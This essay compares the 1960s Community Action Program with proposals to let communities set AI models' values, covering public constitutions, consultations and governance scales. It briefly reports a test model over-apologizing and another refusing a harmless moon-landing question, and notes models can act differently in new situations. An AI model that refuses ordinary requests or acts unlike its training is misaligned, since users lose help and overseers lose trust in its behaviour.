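# Lessons of the 1960s Community Action Program for Letting Communities Set the Values of AI Models

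## The Community Action Program and how it worked

The Community Action Program (CAP) was a United States federal program that funded local antipoverty agencies from 1964 onward. Congress created it in the Economic Opportunity Act, the central law of President Lyndon B. Johnson's War on Poverty, and required that poor people take part in running the work it funded. The Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO), a new agency inside the Executive Office of the President, made grants to community action agencies (CAAs), the local public or nonprofit bodies that planned and ran this work. The program gave poor residents a formal role in decisions that mayors, governors and welfare departments had kept to themselves, but Congress began to narrow that role within three years.

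The 1964 Act attempted to transfer power over antipoverty policy from those who had the money and the offices to people who had neither. Some people now propose a comparable transfer for AI models. The company or public body that trains a model and controls its release (the developer) currently decides what the model should prefer, refuse or weigh. Some developers set this down in an AI constitution, a written statement of principles that they train the model to follow. Under the proposal, the decision would instead belong to the affected public, the people who bear the consequences of a model whether or not they use it. They would then hold value-setting power, which is more than a right to be heard. Would the things that went wrong under the 1964 Act go wrong again if communities formally set the values of AI models?

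### The War on Poverty and the 1964 Act

Johnson declared war on poverty in his State of the Union address of January 1964. According to Bailey and Duquette's *How Johnson Fought the War on Poverty* (2014), about 35 million Americans were poor at the time, roughly a fifth of the population, living on less than $3,000 a year. In his March message to Congress, Johnson promised every community "the opportunity to develop a comprehensive plan to fight its own poverty" (Congressional Research Service, *Community Services Block Grants (CSBG)*, 2016).

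The idea of local agencies came from earlier, much smaller experiments. In its administrative history, the Office of Economic Opportunity traced the idea to the Ford Foundation's grants for city slums, which the foundation called "gray areas", and to President Kennedy's Committee on Juvenile Delinquency, which paid for planning in sixteen cities. The committee took its theory from the sociologists Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin, who held that delinquency arose from the social system around young people, so the remedy was to reorganize slum neighborhoods rather than treat individuals. Sanford Kravitz, who coordinated the committee's program, later judged some of its grants outright failures and others mixed successes. He thought they had shown that welfare services often failed to reach the poor and that planners almost entirely excluded the residents they meant to help. In December 1963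 William Cannon of the Budget Bureau suggested ten demonstration areas, each with its own development corporation. Within a week officials had turned this proposal for a modest trial into the core of the antipoverty plan.

Sargent Shriver, the head of the Peace Corps and Kennedy's brother-in-law, led the task force that drafted the bill. The Senate passed it by 61 to 34 and the House by 226 to 185. According to Bailey and Duquette, about half of the Act's funding went to CAP. The rest paid for programs with a direct line of command from Washington, such as the Job Corps, which trained young people in residential centers, and VISTA, a domestic volunteer service.

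Title II of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 88-452* (1964), as the Act is formally numbered, set four conditions for a community action program:

1. It had to mobilize the public and private resources of a community, which could be anything from a town to a group of counties or a whole state.
2. It had to provide services and other activities on a scale that gave "promise of progress" toward eliminating poverty or one of its causes.
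3. It had to operate with the "maximum feasible participation" of the people who lived in the areas and belonged to the groups it served.
4. A public or private nonprofit agency, other than a political party, had to run or coordinate it.

The Act did not define "maximum feasible participation", and officials soon disagreed about its meaning. Title II did not mention a governing board, a number of seats or an election, but it authorized the OEO director to add whatever criteria he thought appropriate. The rules on who would sit on a board therefore came at first from OEO's handbooks, which the director could rewrite without going back to Congress.

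### One grant, step by step

Suppose several charities in a city set up a nonprofit corporation early in 1965 and applied for CAP money. A private body qualified if it had already worked on poverty, or if a public agency or an established antipoverty organization sponsored it. City governments, county governments and universities could also apply. The corporation could ask first for a grant to plan its program and later for one to run it.

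The application went to OEO. Under the Act, the director had to consider how common poverty was in the area, using evidence such as unemployment, infant mortality, school dropout rates and housing conditions, and whether the applicant could use the money quickly and efficiently. OEO's own standards ruled out programs that had very high costs per person, that a community could not find staff for, or that the intended beneficiaries opposed. Inspectors looked closely at the makeup of the board, and even telephoned people to check whether they were really poor. Edgar May, who later ran the Office of Inspection, told OEO's historians that Shriver's reliance on the inspectors' reports gave the inspectors a virtual veto over early grants. In December 1966 Shriver moved most approvals out of Washington to seven regional directors, who could sign planning grants of up to $75,000 and administrative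 grants of up to $500,000.

The plan also went to the state's governor, who had thirty days to reject it. Supporters of the bill had accepted this veto to win over southern Democrats, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Economic Opportunity Act of 1964* (2006). From October 1965, the OEO director could override a governor's veto of a CAP grant. Governors seldom used the veto. By September 1967, OEO had counted 28 vetoes in 21,000 grants across all the programs the veto covered.

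If the governor did not object, OEO paid the corporation directly, without passing the money through the state or city. Bailey and Duquette say this design was meant to let each community shape its own program and to let Washington work around segregated local governments that kept Black and poor residents out of decisions. Mayors had no legal power to stop a grant. The U.S. Conference of Mayors had endorsed the bill with the reservation that the funds should pass through an official local poverty agency, but Congress left that condition out of the 1964 Act.

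For the first two years, OEO could pay up to 90 percent of a program's cost. The community had to supply the rest, in cash or as office space, equipment or services, on top of what it already spent for similar purposes. After two years the federal share was to fall to 50 percent unless the director found that a higher share was necessary. Congress let the director distribute only a fifth of the money among the states at his discretion. A formula based on welfare recipients, unemployment and children in very poor families determined how most of the rest was distributed. The Act did not specify which counties within a state should receive grants.

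### Boards, neighborhood councils and staff

Once the grant arrived, the CAA's board chose which neighborhoods to concentrate on, decided which programs to run or hand to other organizations, and hired the director. Much depended on board members attending meetings. When OEO reviewed the agency in Reno County, Kansas, the board had not met for six months, and the director and assistant director had resigned. No program there ever received funds.

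OEO's *Community Action Program Guide* of February 1965 called for each community action agency's board to include members from local government, private community leadership, and the areas and groups the agency served. Congress later made this three-part board a legal requirement. According to the National Archives' *Records of the Community Services Administration*, later OEO directives asked each agency to identify its poorest neighborhoods and let the residents of each choose an advisory council. These councils were to influence programs in their own neighborhoods and select the representatives of the poor on the citywide board.

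According to Knapp's *Community Action Program*, the staff were professional social workers, academics and newly trained local people. During fiscal year 1967, CAAs employed some 85,000 poor people in what OEO called subprofessional jobs. In South Barelas, a Spanish-speaking community outside Albuquerque, the local CAA hired a neighborhood man as an employment counselor, and in three months he placed 197 people in temporary or permanent work. Many staff worked in neighborhood centers, of which there were about 700 by the middle of 1967; one in Waterloo, Iowa, brought together the activities of 17 agencies. Some staff had a more political task. OEO's *Community Action Workbook* of March 1965 suggested that trained organizers help the poor form independent groups to press for their own interests. *A History of Community Action in Brief* (2013), from the association of state community services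 programs (NASCSP), likewise describes CAAs as both service providers and advocates that challenged the established agencies.

According to the National Archives, local CAAs did not originate most of the service programs they ran, although OEO's official position was that communities knew their own problems best and that Washington should avoid a prepackaged list of programs. OEO designed these "national emphasis programs" itself and attached federal guidelines to them. The best known was Head Start, which prepared poor children for school. Funding figures support the archivists' view, since a 1966 *Weekly Summary* of the poverty program, archived at Georgia Tech, lists about $194 million for Head Start, equal to three-tenths of all CAP funds for that fiscal year. Boards had real discretion over where a program operated and whom it hired, but much less over its design. The Act also set aside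 up to 15 percent of CAP money for research, training and demonstrations, and OEO could start such projects without the consent of the local government or its CAA.

### How large the program became

Congress voted $300 million for community action in October 1964, and the total for fiscal year 1966 was more than twice that. The figures for later years are ceilings rather than records of spending, and they differ in what they cover. The 1966 amendments set a ceiling for Title II as a whole, and the *Economic Opportunity Amendments of 1967* (1967) set one for nearly all the programs under the Act.

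| Fiscal year | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $300 million | Appropriation for community action |
| 1966 | $652.7 million | Federal funds for community action |
| 1967 | $846 million | Maximum that Congress authorized for Title II |
| 1968 | $1.98 billion | Maximum that Congress authorized for nearly all programs under the Act |
| 1969 | $2.18 billion | OEO's full budget request, all programs |

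If CAP kept its usual half of the funding, the 1968 ceiling left it a little under $1 billion. Most of the 1966 money went to the hundred or so largest cities. Divided evenly among 1,000 agencies, it would have come to about $650,000 each.

Counts of CAAs for the end of the decade range from about 1,000 to 1,600, mostly because many small agencies were merged. There were 415 agencies in June 1965 and more than 1,000 a year later, about 80 percent of them private nonprofits. Wyzalek, in *Office of Economic Opportunity*, gives 1,600 for 1968, covering 2,300 of the 3,300 counties he counts in the country. That year OEO required many small single-county agencies to merge into larger ones. His figure of about 1,000 for 1969 covers agencies that OEO recognized after local officials designated them under the Green Amendment, the 1967 change that let local governments take over CAAs. Those officials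 designated more than 95 percent of existing agencies, so the amendment can explain only a small part of the drop. Since mergers explain most of it, the lower number does not mean that hundreds of communities lost their program. OEO's own total of "over 1,000" for fiscal year 1967 is a minimum and excludes 61 agencies that served Indian tribes.

### Timeline, 1964 to 1981

- January 8, 1964: Johnson declares war on poverty.
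- March 16, 1964: Johnson sends the Economic Opportunity bill to Congress.
- August 20, 1964: Johnson signs the Act, which creates OEO and CAP.
- October 3, 1964: Congress appropriates $800 million for OEO, including $300 million for community action.
- February 1965: OEO publishes its first guide for CAAs.
- October 9, 1965: Congress lets the OEO director override a governor's veto of a CAP grant.
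- November 8, 1966: Congress reserves one-third of the seats on CAA boards for representatives whom the poor choose.
- December 23, 1967: The Green Amendment becomes law.
- March 1968: Bertrand Harding becomes acting director of OEO after Shriver resigns.
- 1973: President Nixon requests no money for CAP and his appointee tries to close OEO; Congress provides the money anyway and a federal court intervenes.
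- January 4, 1975: The Community Services Administration replaces OEO under the U.S. Congress's *Headstart, Economic Opportunity, and Community Partnership Act of 1974* (1975).
- August 13, 1981: Congress repeals most of the 1964 Act and moves the funding of CAAs to block grants, which the states administer.

### Consultation and control

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the federal government on citizen participation in its Model Cities program for poor urban areas, saw that officials used the word "participation" for very different arrangements. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) she sorted them by how much power they gave to the people without it, with examples from urban renewal, the antipoverty program and Model Cities. Her ladder has eight rungs:

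| Rung, from the top | What citizens can do | Arnstein's group |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen control | Govern the program and manage it | Citizen power |
| Delegated power | Make the main decisions on a particular plan | Citizen power |
| Partnership | Share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone | Citizen power |
| Placation | Advise or hold a few seats, while others keep the final say | Tokenism |
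| Consultation | Give opinions in surveys, meetings and hearings | Tokenism |
| Informing | Receive information, with little chance to reply | Tokenism |
| Therapy | Attend activities meant to correct their own supposed faults | Nonparticipation |
| Manipulation | Sit on powerless committees that lend officials support | Nonparticipation |

The main dividing line runs between placation and partnership. Below it, officials may listen carefully and even follow the advice, but they are free to ignore it. Arnstein used CAA boards as an example of placation because officials could handpick a few poor members who answered to no constituency, and the majority could outvote them. On a board of thirty with ten representatives of the poor, the ten share control only if some decisions need their consent or if they can find six allies among the other twenty.

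Arnstein admitted that the ladder simplified matters. It treats the powerful and the powerless as two blocs, though each has its own factions, and it leaves out obstacles such as racism among the powerful and a lack of money or organization among the powerless. It also rates each body separately, although a CAA was under OEO. Residents could in principle control every seat on a local board and still depend on a federal director for the next grant and its rules.

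The same test applies to AI. A developer that surveys the public about a model's behavior and then decides for itself has only consulted people, however many reply. The public would have the power to set the model's values only if the developer had to follow the public's decision even when it disagreed.

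## How public input reaches AI models, and who has the last word

A community action agency's board could vote to open a neighborhood center and then hire people to run it, but a public vote on what an AI model should refuse to do has no effect until the developer acts on it, usually by training the model further. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have asked members of the public how AI should behave. Their methods differed, but each company kept the final decision.

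### From a written principle to a model's behavior

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. The developer then trains it to answer questions acceptably. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and the developer rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. Nobody has to write down the values behind those choices. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many of these comparisons with a list of written principles. As Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues point out in *Living constitutions* (2026), people can read, cite and dispute such a text. A community that wants to influence a model therefore has a specific text to amend.

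Training on the text has three steps:

1. The model answers a prompt, criticizes its own answer in light of the constitution and rewrites it. The developer trains the model to produce answers like the rewritten ones.
2. The model gives two answers to each of many prompts, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".
3. The developer uses these choices to train a preference model, which scores answers, and then rewards the main model for answers that score well.

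Engineers' choices during training can give a principle a strong effect or almost none. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's 2023 account of its experiment with a public constitution, describes two such choices. Early models in the experiment answered the greeting "hey" with an apology for their previous responses because the training weighted harmlessness too heavily, and the team had to reduce that weight. The team also used the same training prompts for the public's constitution as for its own, which it later called a likely mistake. A principle about medical advice, for instance, has little effect on a model if none of the training prompts involve a medical question.

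The grader model also has to interpret the principles citizens agree on. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who apply general rules to cases the drafters did not foresee. Citizens may agree that a model should be respectful, but during training the grader decides whether a blunt answer to a particular question was respectful.

| Stage | What someone has to decide | Who decides |
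|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Which principles to include, and in what words | The developer's staff, sometimes after consulting the public |
| Preparation | Which prompts to train on, and how much weight each aim gets | The developer's engineers |
| Training | Which of two answers fits a principle better | A grader model that the developer chose |
| Testing | Which tests to run, and what result is good enough | The developer |
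| Release | Whether customers get the new model | The developer |
| Revision | When to reopen the text | The developer |

Even when a developer tries to follow its own text, its models may not fully do so. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company's models do not fully match the Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution. Training can lag behind a new version of the text, teach something unintended or leave out rare situations. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

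### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, asked about a thousand Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the result in *Collective Constitutional AI* as, to their knowledge, the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

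The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region. Huang and colleagues could not balance the group by race because they depended on the company's demographic data. They also excluded people who had not recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, since unscreened participants in pilot tests had submitted confused or off-topic statements. They assumed that the screening would not bias the sample much, and cited a survey in which 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. That leaves about four in ten who had not, and they are also part of the affected public.

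Participants voted on Polis, an open-source website where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Staff then turned the statements into a constitution. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, removing those that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a new constitution could not give the model the means to report anything.

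The researchers used the votes to choose among the rest. Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, with 708 people in the larger and 386 in the smaller before the removal of invalid entries. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated rate of agreement in one group by the rate in the other:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

This score, called group-aware consensus, runs from 0 to 1, and the cutoff was 0.723. If a statement was equally popular in both groups, a little over 85 percent of each had to agree with it for it to pass. Suppose that everyone in the larger group and half of the smaller one supported a statement. About 82 percent of all participants would have backed it, but it would have scored only 0.5 and failed. The rule kept the smaller group, about a third of participants, from being outvoted, but it also let that group block principles.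 The statements that failed for lack of agreement between the groups included two opposites: that AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The public constitution therefore didn't tell the model which to put first.

The researchers, rather than the voters, decided how many of the public's ideas to accept. They counted 95 ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the public's 95 highest-scoring ideas, partly because they feared that training might fail on a very different text. They also merged similar statements so that an idea did not gain weight just because many people had submitted it. For example, three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination became one principle. Anthropic conceded that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and said it was unsure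 whether it had struck the right balance. Finally, the researchers reworded each statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that".

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) shared about half its ideas with the company's own constitution. Compared with the company's version, it put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do rather than what it should avoid.

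Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one standard. The public and standard models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 percent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent). Human raters found them equally helpful and gave the standard model a barely significant advantage on harmlessness. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, a difference that Anthropic called clear but small. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence, while the standard model refused to answer. The public model declined to answer political opinion questions more often, and its answers were slightly less similar to those of every political group than the standard model's were.

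Changing the text had clearly changed the model, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed each of the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and test constitutions, noted that researchers still had not investigated this. The experiment also left the model to handle conflicts between principles, so a community that had voted for both honesty and kindness would not have decided what the model should do when it could not follow both.

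According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic used the public constitution for a research model and later used one of its clauses in training a model that it released. It never applied the whole constitution to a product. Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3 describes the clause as telling the model to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, see the adoption of only one clause as a sign of how little power such consultation gives participants. Anthropic was unusually open about its judgment calls and mistakes, but it had not committed to adopting what the public chose.

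### OpenAI and Meta

In 2023, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced a grant program called Democratic Inputs to AI. It selected ten teams to test different methods of asking the public what rules AI should follow. OpenAI said at the outset that the experiments were not meant to bind it for the time being. The teams soon found that public opinion could shift from one day to the next, that it was hard to recruit people across digital and cultural divides, and that polarized groups seldom agreed, according to VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR*. After the grants, OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team to continue the research.

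One project from the same year gave participants some influence over the agenda. An assembly held with OpenAI in June 2023 began with a survey of 1,000 Americans, whose answers helped set the topics for an online discussion, according to a transcript published by PDIS, the Taiwanese government's digital innovation office. OpenAI responded in a report, but the participants had no power to change a model.

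OpenAI's own large study followed two years later. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All of them had to be able to read English. OpenAI showed each person between 5 and 20 prompts and asked them to rank four possible answers to each and explain their choices. Participants did not read or amend the Model Spec. OpenAI also wrote the prompts. According to a follow-up post by the company, they were synthetic and covered parts of the Model Spec on which people could plausibly disagree, such as fairness, erotica and political manipulation.

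OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to that document. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80 percent of the time. They differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure is weak evidence that the public endorsed the Model Spec, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. That training may have pushed its rankings toward the participants' views regardless of what was in the Model Spec.

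OpenAI's researchers then turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, as did a reasoning model in a parallel method. The company's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. The proposals they did not adopt concerned tailored political content and erotica for adults, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. It justified keeping a veto on the grounds that participants had judged one prompt at a time and had not considered what would happen if millions of users could produce targeted political messages. This is a real limit of the method, but OpenAI had chosen that method. Participants who had met, heard evidence and discussed the wider effects might have reached a different answer, and the company would have had less reason to overrule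 them.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, came closer to that model in its Community Forums. For its 2023 forum on generative AI, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss the subject in small groups. The forums are meant to be representative, but Ovadya and colleagues say they only inform Meta's policies and product decisions. Meta decided when to hold them and what to ask, and it could disregard the answers.

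Some researchers have since tried to leave fewer decisions to staff in turning the public's words into the final text. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, used comments that people had already written for other studies, including their views on what principles AI should follow. A language model rephrased the comments as principles, and software grouped similar ones, summarized each group and selected the most representative. Reviewers preferred the resulting constitution to one produced by another automated method. The technique could handle far more comments than a team of three researchers can merge by hand. But it does not give the public more power, because whoever runs the software still chooses the data, the settings and the number of principles, and no developer has promised to train on the result.

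### Who can change the texts now

Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution that the company published for Claude in January 2026, after seeking comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. The company can revise it at any time, and the public has no vote on changes.

OpenAI says that any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and that a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. Dozens of employees have contributed text directly, according to the company. Outsiders can send feedback, which OpenAI says has led to many changes. The latest revision listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), from August 18, covered topics such as how models should relate to teenagers and respond to false premises, and OpenAI announced it as the company's own decision.

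The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets civil society groups contribute to codes of practice for general-purpose models, but it does not let people affected by a model vote on that model's values. No federal law in the United States gives them that vote either.

### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale for how much power an organization has handed over. It resembles Arnstein's ladder, but they wrote it for AI companies and regulators and modeled its form on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. Each level describes what a democratic process does in place of the organization, which would otherwise decide alone.

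| Level | What the democratic process does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the organization decides alone | Ordinary revisions of Anthropic's constitution and the Model Spec |
| 1 | Gives advice when the organization asks for it | Collective Constitutional AI; Community Forums; OpenAI's 2025 study |
| 2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the organization vetoes or amends it under rules set in advance | None of the cases here |
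| 3 | Makes a decision that the organization cannot veto, if it is feasible and within the agreed subject | None of the cases here |
| 4 | Makes such decisions whenever a set condition occurs, without waiting for an invitation | Rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts, judged by power alone |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes, under a system of checks and balances | None of the cases here |

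Ovadya and colleagues assigned levels to Collective Constitutional AI and the Community Forums. They did not assign one to OpenAI's 2025 study, but their definitions put it at level 1. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts, shows that a technology company can bind itself to the rulings of an outside body. But the board is not democratic, because Meta did not design it to represent the public. Its broader policy advice is also not binding.

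Anthropic could have reached level 2 with the same participants and website if it had published its criteria for merging, rewording and rejecting statements before the vote. A binding promise to adopt the result would have raised the process to level 3. Such a promise can be limited. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a decision might bind for two years, or until a model passes a certain test. The exception for infeasible decisions needs equal care. In 2023 the moderators removed statements they considered technically infeasible, and a developer that made that judgment alone could use the exception to reject decisions for other reasons.

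The level measures only the transfer of power, and Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of the process separately. They ask whether participants represent the population, understand the issue, have time to deliberate and can withstand manipulation. They also ask whether the organization can bind itself, and whether the public knows about and accepts the process. A poor process at a high level can commit everyone to a bad decision.

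On this scale, the Community Action Program went further than any of the AI consultations. A CAA's board could decide where to work and whom to hire without waiting for OEO to accept its advice, so it held roughly level 3 power in those matters. The AI consultations have not yet given the public enough power for the failures of a real transfer to occur. Their record can show whether people can express views about a model, but the 1960s offer better evidence about what happens when such views are binding.

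### Communities that train their own models

Some researchers would avoid the contest over a single text by giving each community its own version of a model. This is possible because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behavior. A community can download an open-weight model, train it further on its own examples or constitution, and run it on computers it controls. The original developer cannot then veto the changes.

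Peter and Devlin argue that the usual training methods concentrate power in the companies that define what counts as helpful or harmful. They want communities to set a model's values for each particular use, because a principle that suits a chatbot advising voters could ruin a character in a video game, or the reverse. *Positive Alignment* (2026), by Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, likewise argues that users and communities should decide what goals a system pursues. It recommends many centers of oversight, partly because a company that trained its own idea of a good life into a model would risk paternalism.

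Others would extend community control to the data and institutions around the model. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a "Right to AI" with four tiers, from consumers who can only fill in feedback forms to citizens who govern the system. At the highest tier, communities would hold data in local trusts, own training datasets as cooperatives and convene citizens' assemblies to oversee a model's use. Beltoft and colleagues prefer a model that belongs to a whole country, and use Denmark as their example. Citizens would repeatedly revise the model's constitution, which would also record lasting disagreements. They acknowledge that somebody must design the first procedure before any procedure exists to authorize it.

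A community-owned adaptation resembles a CAA more than the other proposals do, and it has some of the same limits. Local boards ran Head Start to a federal design, and a community that adapts an open-weight model also starts with the developer's model, including whatever views it learned from its original data. The community depends on the developer for newer weights, and it needs scarce skills. Anthropic reported that its team might not have been able to train the public constitution model without close help from the people who invented the method. A poor neighborhood could own its adaptation on paper while a contractor made most of the decisions. Mushkani and colleagues accept that citizen control requires technical expertise, institutional support and ways of resolving conflicts, all of which cost money.

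### How a model's values differ from an antipoverty budget

Lessons from the 1960s need some adjustment to apply to AI, because communities would control something different. CAP money went to more than 1,000 separate agencies, so if a board in New Mexico made a poor choice, a family in Iowa was unlikely to notice. Laukkonen and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, and many of them share the same few models. Changing one model's values can affect all its users at once, so a mistake reaches more people and groups have more reason to compete for control of the decision.

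Factions can also divide money more easily than values. A board with $650,000 can pay for both a clinic and a job center, even if neither side gets all it wanted, but a model cannot both write a targeted political message for a user and refuse to write it. OpenAI does let users change a model's defaults, though not its hard rules, so each community could choose its own defaults for tone or formality without limiting the others' choices. The worst conflicts are likely to be over the hard rules, which apply to everyone.

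The two cases also differ in who bears the consequences. A CAA could map the neighborhoods it served, but no electoral roll lists everyone a model affects. People who never use a model can still be turned down for a job or receive a fraudulent message because of it, and they may live in another country. A vote of users alone, or of one town, would therefore leave out part of the affected public. This is a particular problem for community-owned adaptations, because a community could vote for a permissive model and leave outsiders to deal with the results.

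Finally, the public would depend on the developer to carry out its decision and to show that it had done so. Residents could visit a neighborhood center to see whether it was open, and OEO could send inspectors, but an outsider who talks to a model cannot tell which constitution the developer trained it on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) surveys techniques that can certify that a particular program produced a particular output. These could expose a company that secretly ran a different model from the one it claimed to run, but checking whether the model obeyed a principle about fairness would still require tests of its behavior. OpenAI published such tests for the Model Spec in March 2026, with examples that cover as many of its statements as possible. The company wrote these tests itself, so a public with formal power would have good reason to want its own.

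### Himmelreich's objection

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He gives five reasons. First, AI does not by itself create a need for this kind of democratic legitimation. Second, public participation would duplicate institutions that already govern companies and technologies. Third, it would take time and money, and the burden would fall unfairly. Fourth, participants could overlook important moral questions and create new problems. Fifth, participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it. Himmelreich would rather make the agencies and officials who already carry out collective decisions more democratic.

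Some evidence from AI consultations supports him. OpenAI's participants ranked answers without weighing the effects on society, which is the kind of omission he predicts. Participation that requires little of a developer can also be shallow. In the Anthropic experiment, for example, people voted on short statements without discussing them.

Ovadya and colleagues would agree that the public need not decide everything, and would leave most choices to individual users. They see the strongest case for democratic decisions where a model affects third parties who cannot easily opt out and the stakes are high enough to justify the process. They answer the charge of duplication by arguing that governments often act slowly, may themselves be undemocratic, and have limited reach over companies that operate across borders. Legislatures can forbid certain uses of AI, but they do not currently decide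 how Claude or ChatGPT should answer a contested question. A public process could fill that gap, although a sample of 1,000 people has a weaker claim to do so than an elected legislature would.

Himmelreich's argument is a good reason not to ask the public to supervise every stage of a model's development. It is a weaker reason to reject a binding vote on a few hard rules that affect people who never chose to use the model, provided the voters have time to learn about the consequences. Someone would still have to define who may take part in such a vote and how much authority they have, which the phrase "maximum feasible participation" left open.

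## What "maximum feasible participation" was supposed to mean

The officials who wrote the clause never agreed on how much power it gave the poor. They had worked on, or closely watched, three earlier experiments in which residents had quite different roles, and each man interpreted the clause based on the experiment he knew best.

### Mobilization for Youth, Gray Areas and the President's Committee

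Mobilization for Youth began on the Lower East Side of Manhattan. In 1958 the Henry Street Settlement, a neighborhood charity, wanted money for a broad attack on delinquency and asked Columbia University's School of Social Work for help. According to the Office of Economic Opportunity, the settlement and other local groups built the new organization around a research project designed by Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin, whose theory of delinquency the Kennedy administration later adopted.

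The organization's board seated Columbia staff, city officials and residents together. David Hackett, who headed the staff of President Kennedy's Committee on Juvenile Delinquency, recalled in an oral history, *Interview I* (1980), that the city officials suddenly realized the organization had started some of the neighborhood's rent strikes and was lobbying against the city. He called the arrangement a "conflict model" and concluded that residents and officials could not usefully sit on the same board.

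The Ford Foundation's Gray Areas grants gave residents a smaller part. By 1962 the foundation was paying for work in seven cities and across North Carolina, mostly through new corporations that coordinated existing agencies. The nine-man board of New Haven's corporation represented the mayor, the redevelopment agency, the board of education, private charities, Yale University and one citizens' group. Ten new schools were to stay open all day and evening as neighborhood centers, with community workers to link residents and agencies. Residents would mainly receive better services. According to the Office of Economic Opportunity's history, CAP took over nearly all of this plan and added a requirement that the poor take part.

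Hackett traced that addition to his own committee. Before its program began, he spent about six months asking people in Harlem, Watts and other poor neighborhoods what they would do with federal money, and he concluded that local leaders had to help design the work. Of the places that received the committee's planning grants, Harlem impressed him most. Two rival groups there, one led by the psychologist Kenneth Clark and the other by Congressman Adam Clayton Powell, received planning money through the mayor's office. After eighteen months they merged and produced one plan. The mayor could then negotiate with one organization instead of fifty or a hundred. Hackett expected a confrontation in any case, and he wanted it to be about a plan that residents had thought through.

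### How the clause entered the bill

Richard Boone, who had worked at the Ford Foundation and then with Hackett, urged the task force that prepared the War on Poverty to include participation. In an oral history, *Interview I* (Yarmolinsky, 1970), Adam Yarmolinsky, Sargent Shriver's deputy on the task force, described one of its first large meetings, held within days of Shriver's appointment in February 1964. Yarmolinsky remarked that Boone had raised participation several times, and Boone asked how many more times he would have to raise it before it went into the program. "Oh, two or three," Yarmolinsky said. Boone did, and it went in. Yarmolinsky could not remember whether Boone had already used the exact words "maximum feasible participation."

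Justice Department lawyers drafted the bill under Norbert Schlei, an assistant attorney general. OEO's history credits the community action language mostly to five men, among them Hackett, Boone and Frederick Hayes, an official in the federal urban renewal agency. But in *Interview I* (1981), also an oral history, Hayes said he believed the participation requirement was already in the draft when he joined a day-long meeting on Title II, and he took this as a sign that Boone had helped prepare it. The group argued about whether private nonprofit corporations could receive grants, because some members feared that southern governments would refuse to take part. It also discussed how much money to reserve for research, but Hayes remembered no discussion of participation. Boone is therefore the most likely source of the phrase, though neither account establishes who wrote it down.

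Congress gave the phrase hardly more attention. Hackett said that only Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, explained to Congress what it meant, and that nobody really questioned him about it. Kennedy's testimony stressed that the poor should be involved in planning. Yarmolinsky recalled long negotiations over other parts of the bill, including aid to pupils in Catholic schools, the governors' veto, and the share of Job Corps centers that would do conservation work. Those provisions had organized supporters and opponents who cared about the exact wording. The mayors had a strong interest in how CAAs would be run, but the reservation they attached to their endorsement was about the route the money would take.

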